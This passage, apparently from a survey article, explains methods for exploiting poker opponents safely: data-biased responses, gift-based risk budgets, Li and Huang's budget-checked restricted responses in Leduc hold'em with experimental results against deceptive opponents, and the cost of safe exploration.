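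Part of the trouble was that the model predicted a call by default wherever it had no data, so the response was designed to exploit calls that Orange might never make. A million hands of data from Orange playing against itself were useless, because Orange avoids many situations that an exploiter would want to reach. Johanson and Bowling got better results by having Orange play against a simple program that never folds and calls or raises at random, which led Orange into more parts of the game.

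Their solution, the data-biased response, uses a separate probability of following the model at each information set. With n observations there, one version sets it to

P_max × n/(s + n),

where s is a constant and P_max is an overall limit. At an information set with no data the probability is zero, so the modeller prepares for the worst and no longer needs a default rule.

Even without the default, a version that gave the model full weight after a single observation did worse against Orange as its confidence increased, because one or two observations are a poor guide to a frequency. Versions that required ten observations, or increased the weight gradually, avoided this problem even with P_max = 1. They also worked with self-play data, though not as well. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, they gained very little, but they also became only slightly more exploitable as long as P_max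 was below 1.

The formula has a Bayesian interpretation. Johanson and Bowling prove that when P_max = 1, the data-biased response is the best strategy for a modeller who doesn't know which prior to use and prepares for the worst one. The possible priors are all independent Dirichlet priors worth at most s observations. Suppose the opponent has raised three times in ten and s = 5. The model then has weight 10/15, and the expected raising rate ranges from 20 to 53 per cent, depending on the prior. (The equilibrium prior in the earlier example gave 37.) The data-biased response guards against this whole range instead of relying on a single rate, as a Bayesian best response would.

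This avoids the problem of choosing a prior, but it has the same weakness as independent priors in Texas hold'em. After 200 hands, nearly every information set still has n = 0, so the modeller would play close to an equilibrium almost everywhere. The proof and the experiments also assume that the modeller sees both players' cards after every hand.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

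Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that no program could exploit an opponent without risking the game's value. They disproved this in 2015, as Jeary and Turrini explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023). Some mistakes lose money even to an equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call these gifts, and a modeller can risk whatever it has already gained from them.

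One version of their method keeps a running budget k, which starts at zero:

1. Before each hand, the program computes a best response to its model of the opponent and the exploitability of that response.
2. If the exploitability is no more than k, the program plays the response. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy.
3. After the hand, the program finds the most damaging opponent strategy that is consistent with what the opponent did and the card they held.
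4. It works out what its own strategy would earn on average against that opponent, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to k.

The last step uses expected winnings, so a lucky run of cards doesn't increase the budget. Suppose the modeller in the first seat of Kuhn poker plays the equilibrium strategy with γ = 1, bets the king, and gets a call from the jack. Against an opponent who always makes that call, the strategy earns 1/6 of an ante per hand more than the game's value, so k rises to 0.167. The modeller can then play one hand of a strategy that calls with every queen and never opens with the king, which has an exploitability of 0.111, but k is still too small for a strategy that folds every queen and always bets the king. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes more generally that a program can guarantee safety in a repeated game by playing an ε-safe best response and changing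 ε as the match goes on.

This method seriously limits a modeller who wants to exploit a bluffing habit. Against an equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker, every bluffing rate earns the opponent the same amount on average, so a wrong bluffing rate is never a gift. An opponent could bluff with every jack for 1,000 hands, and a modeller with k = 0 would have to keep playing an equilibrium unless the opponent also made a cruder mistake. Much the same applies to the opponents that Caen and colleagues created for Leduc hold'em, whose errors lose nothing against the equilibrium player.

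The accounting is also conservative once exploitation has begun. Suppose the modeller calls with every queen, never opens with a bet, and faces an opponent who always bluffs. The true gain is 0.222 antes per hand. But the opponent holds a jack in only a third of hands, and in the rest their actions are consistent with an opponent who never bluffs. The budget rises by 0.222 after each bluff and falls by 0.111 after each hand without one, so on average it doesn't grow.

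Allowing a small loss at the start would at least let the modeller begin acting on its model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) studies a guarantee that the modeller's total loss compared with a chosen safe strategy stays below a constant, however long the game lasts, while its average result approaches that of the best fixed response. This guarantee is possible in simple one-move games if the modeller sees what every action would have earned. If it sees only its own result, the guarantee is impossible when the safe strategy always takes the same action, but possible when that strategy meets a mild condition.

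The 2015 method needs an exact equilibrium, which is unavailable in very large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the game's value with the worst-case result of the program's starting strategy. An opponent then adds to the budget just by failing to punish that strategy's flaws. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly argues that measuring safety against a perfect equilibrium is too strict when every practical strategy is somewhat exploitable.

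### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang fix a budget in advance and check every strategy against it. Their program plays Leduc hold'em as follows:

1. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 pools by round, type of hand and whether the opponent faces a raise, and counts the actions in each pool. When it hasn't seen the opponent's card, it divides the observation among the possible cards.
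2. It computes a confidence interval for the frequency of each action, and treats a deviation as confirmed only if the whole interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It builds a model by shifting the equilibrium strategy by the smallest deviation within each confirmed interval.
4. It computes a restricted response to this model, with p chosen from seven values between 0 and 0.9.
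5. It searches the complete game for the opponent strategy that would hurt this response the most. If the exploitability is above the budget, here 0.15 chips per hand, it discards the response and tries a lower p.

If the equilibrium raises 30 per cent of the time in some pool and the interval for this opponent runs from 45 to 75 per cent, the program assumes that the opponent raises only 45 per cent of the time. The intervals remain valid however often the program checks them, and the chance of any false confirmation in a match against a fixed opponent is at most 5 per cent, provided the counts behave as the test assumes. The program reconsiders its strategy six times in 800 hands and raises p by at most two steps each time.

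Because the last step doesn't use the model, the program stays within its budget even if a wrong model makes it choose an unprofitable strategy. This guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the program's strategy and adapts to it.

The tests used 24 opponents. Twelve played an equilibrium except for one or two gross blunders, such as folding the best possible hand, and the other 12 deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. Each match lasted 800 hands, with ten trials per opponent. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match and the highest exploitability of any strategy played, both in chips per hand.

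| Method | Gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Yes-or-no rule | 0.034 | 11 | no limit |
| Equilibrium mixed with a best response to the model | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p always 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The yes-or-no rule plays an equilibrium, tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands, and switches to a full best response only once those tests have clearly made money. It often never switched, and the money lost in testing left it behind against three opponents. The third method used the same model as Li and Huang's program, but before each hand it chose a full best response or the equilibrium with equal probability. It gained slightly more, but its exploitability was nearly 14 times the permitted level. Playing a best response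 half the time keeps half of its exploitability, whereas a restricted response is calculated with the possible counter-strategies included from the start.

Li and Huang's method captured 18 per cent of what perfect knowledge would have gained, probably mostly from the blunderers. With p fixed at 0.5, the restricted response gained 0.370 from them but only 0.017 from the subtle deviators. Changing p during the match added little. In a further test on six of the opponents, the adjustable method gained 0.234 with an exploitability of up to 0.254, and a fixed p of 0.7 gained 0.235 with 0.248. However, checking reveals the risk before play, while the user of a fixed p finds out afterwards.

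### Bait and punish

Li and Huang also tested the method against opponents who tried to mislead it. One of them played with a strong, consistent bias until the program began to exploit it, then switched to a best response to the program's strategy. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match. The same program without a budget lost an average of 1.25 per hand, and more than 3 in some hands.

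Another opponent always played a best response to the program's current strategy. In the worst hand, the program's expected loss was 0.0633 chips, exactly the exploitability it had calculated. Without the budget, it lost 1.79 chips per hand. A third opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating, which only delayed detection. In 12,000 hands against these opponents, the program's expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than the small tolerance for numerical error.

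None of these opponents led the program to play a strategy with an exploitability above 0.069, so the tests used less than half of the budget of 0.15. A deceiver who led the program to use the full budget could win up to 120 chips from it over 800 hands. The budget limits the loss per hand and doesn't shrink as losses accumulate, unlike the budget k, which the opponent has to replenish. But the fixed budget lets the program exploit wrong bluffing rates as soon as it has confirmed them.

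### The data cost of confirmation

Li and Huang estimate that the program needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent who takes some action 28 per cent of the time differs from an equilibrium player, who would take it 10 per cent of the time. In 800 hands, each pool gets only 40 to 155 observations.

The program needs this many observations because their formula gives wide intervals. After 100 observations, the interval extends 0.23 on each side of the observed frequency, and after 1,000 it extends 0.07. To confirm a deviation of 0.18, the interval must extend less than 0.08 on each side, because all of it must lie beyond the margin of 0.10. Without the margin, about 160 observations would be enough, and an ordinary 95 per cent interval, for one frequency checked once, would need only about 25.

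In longer matches, Li and Huang used a different test with a margin of 0.05, which is less sensitive at first and more sensitive later. With it, the program exploited one of the 12 subtle deviators after 800 hands, compared with two for the test in the main comparison. It exploited five after 2,400 hands and seven after 5,000, but lost about 0.002 chips per hand against each of two of the seven. Against an opponent who called far too much, the program gained 0.163 per hand in the 2,400-hand matches, while the yes-or-no rule lost 0.061.

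Such strict confirmation isn't necessary for safety, since the budget holds however poor the model is. A Bayesian modeller could pass its average opponent strategy to the same restricted response and check after only a few hands. It would sometimes act on a wrong model, but it would start exploiting an opponent who deviates subtly much sooner. Li and Huang did not test this combination, and like their own method, it would be limited to small games for now. In Leduc hold'em, computing the response takes nearly 7 seconds and checking it takes only 3 milliseconds, but Li and Huang leave a version for full-scale poker to future work.

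Playing more hands doesn't help a program exploit an opponent's mistakes if it never reaches the situations where they occur. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em with five ranks, three opponents made blunders worth 1.30 to 1.39 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter. The program gained nothing from these blunders in 800 hands because they occurred only in a situation that equilibrium play rarely reaches, and it never collected enough observations to justify going there more often.

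One solution is to spend part of the budget on exploration. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, calculates how often a player can reach a given decision of the opponent without the worst-case result falling below a chosen floor. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium strategy with γ = 1 tests whether the opponent calls with the queen in 22 per cent of hands, at no risk. Betting every jack and king would raise this to 33 per cent but make the strategy exploitable by 0.222 antes per hand, a worst-case loss of 0.02 antes per hand for each extra percentage point. Guo proves that in any such game the loss per extra percentage point never falls as the player observes the decision more often.

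The number of hands needed is inversely proportional to how often the player sees the relevant cards and to the square of the desired margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as many hands. In one of Guo's experiments, the opponent folded too often on the river and never changed strategy. Learning from public actions alone let the program guarantee a gain of 0.485. Safe probes raised this to 0.692, but it took a million hands.
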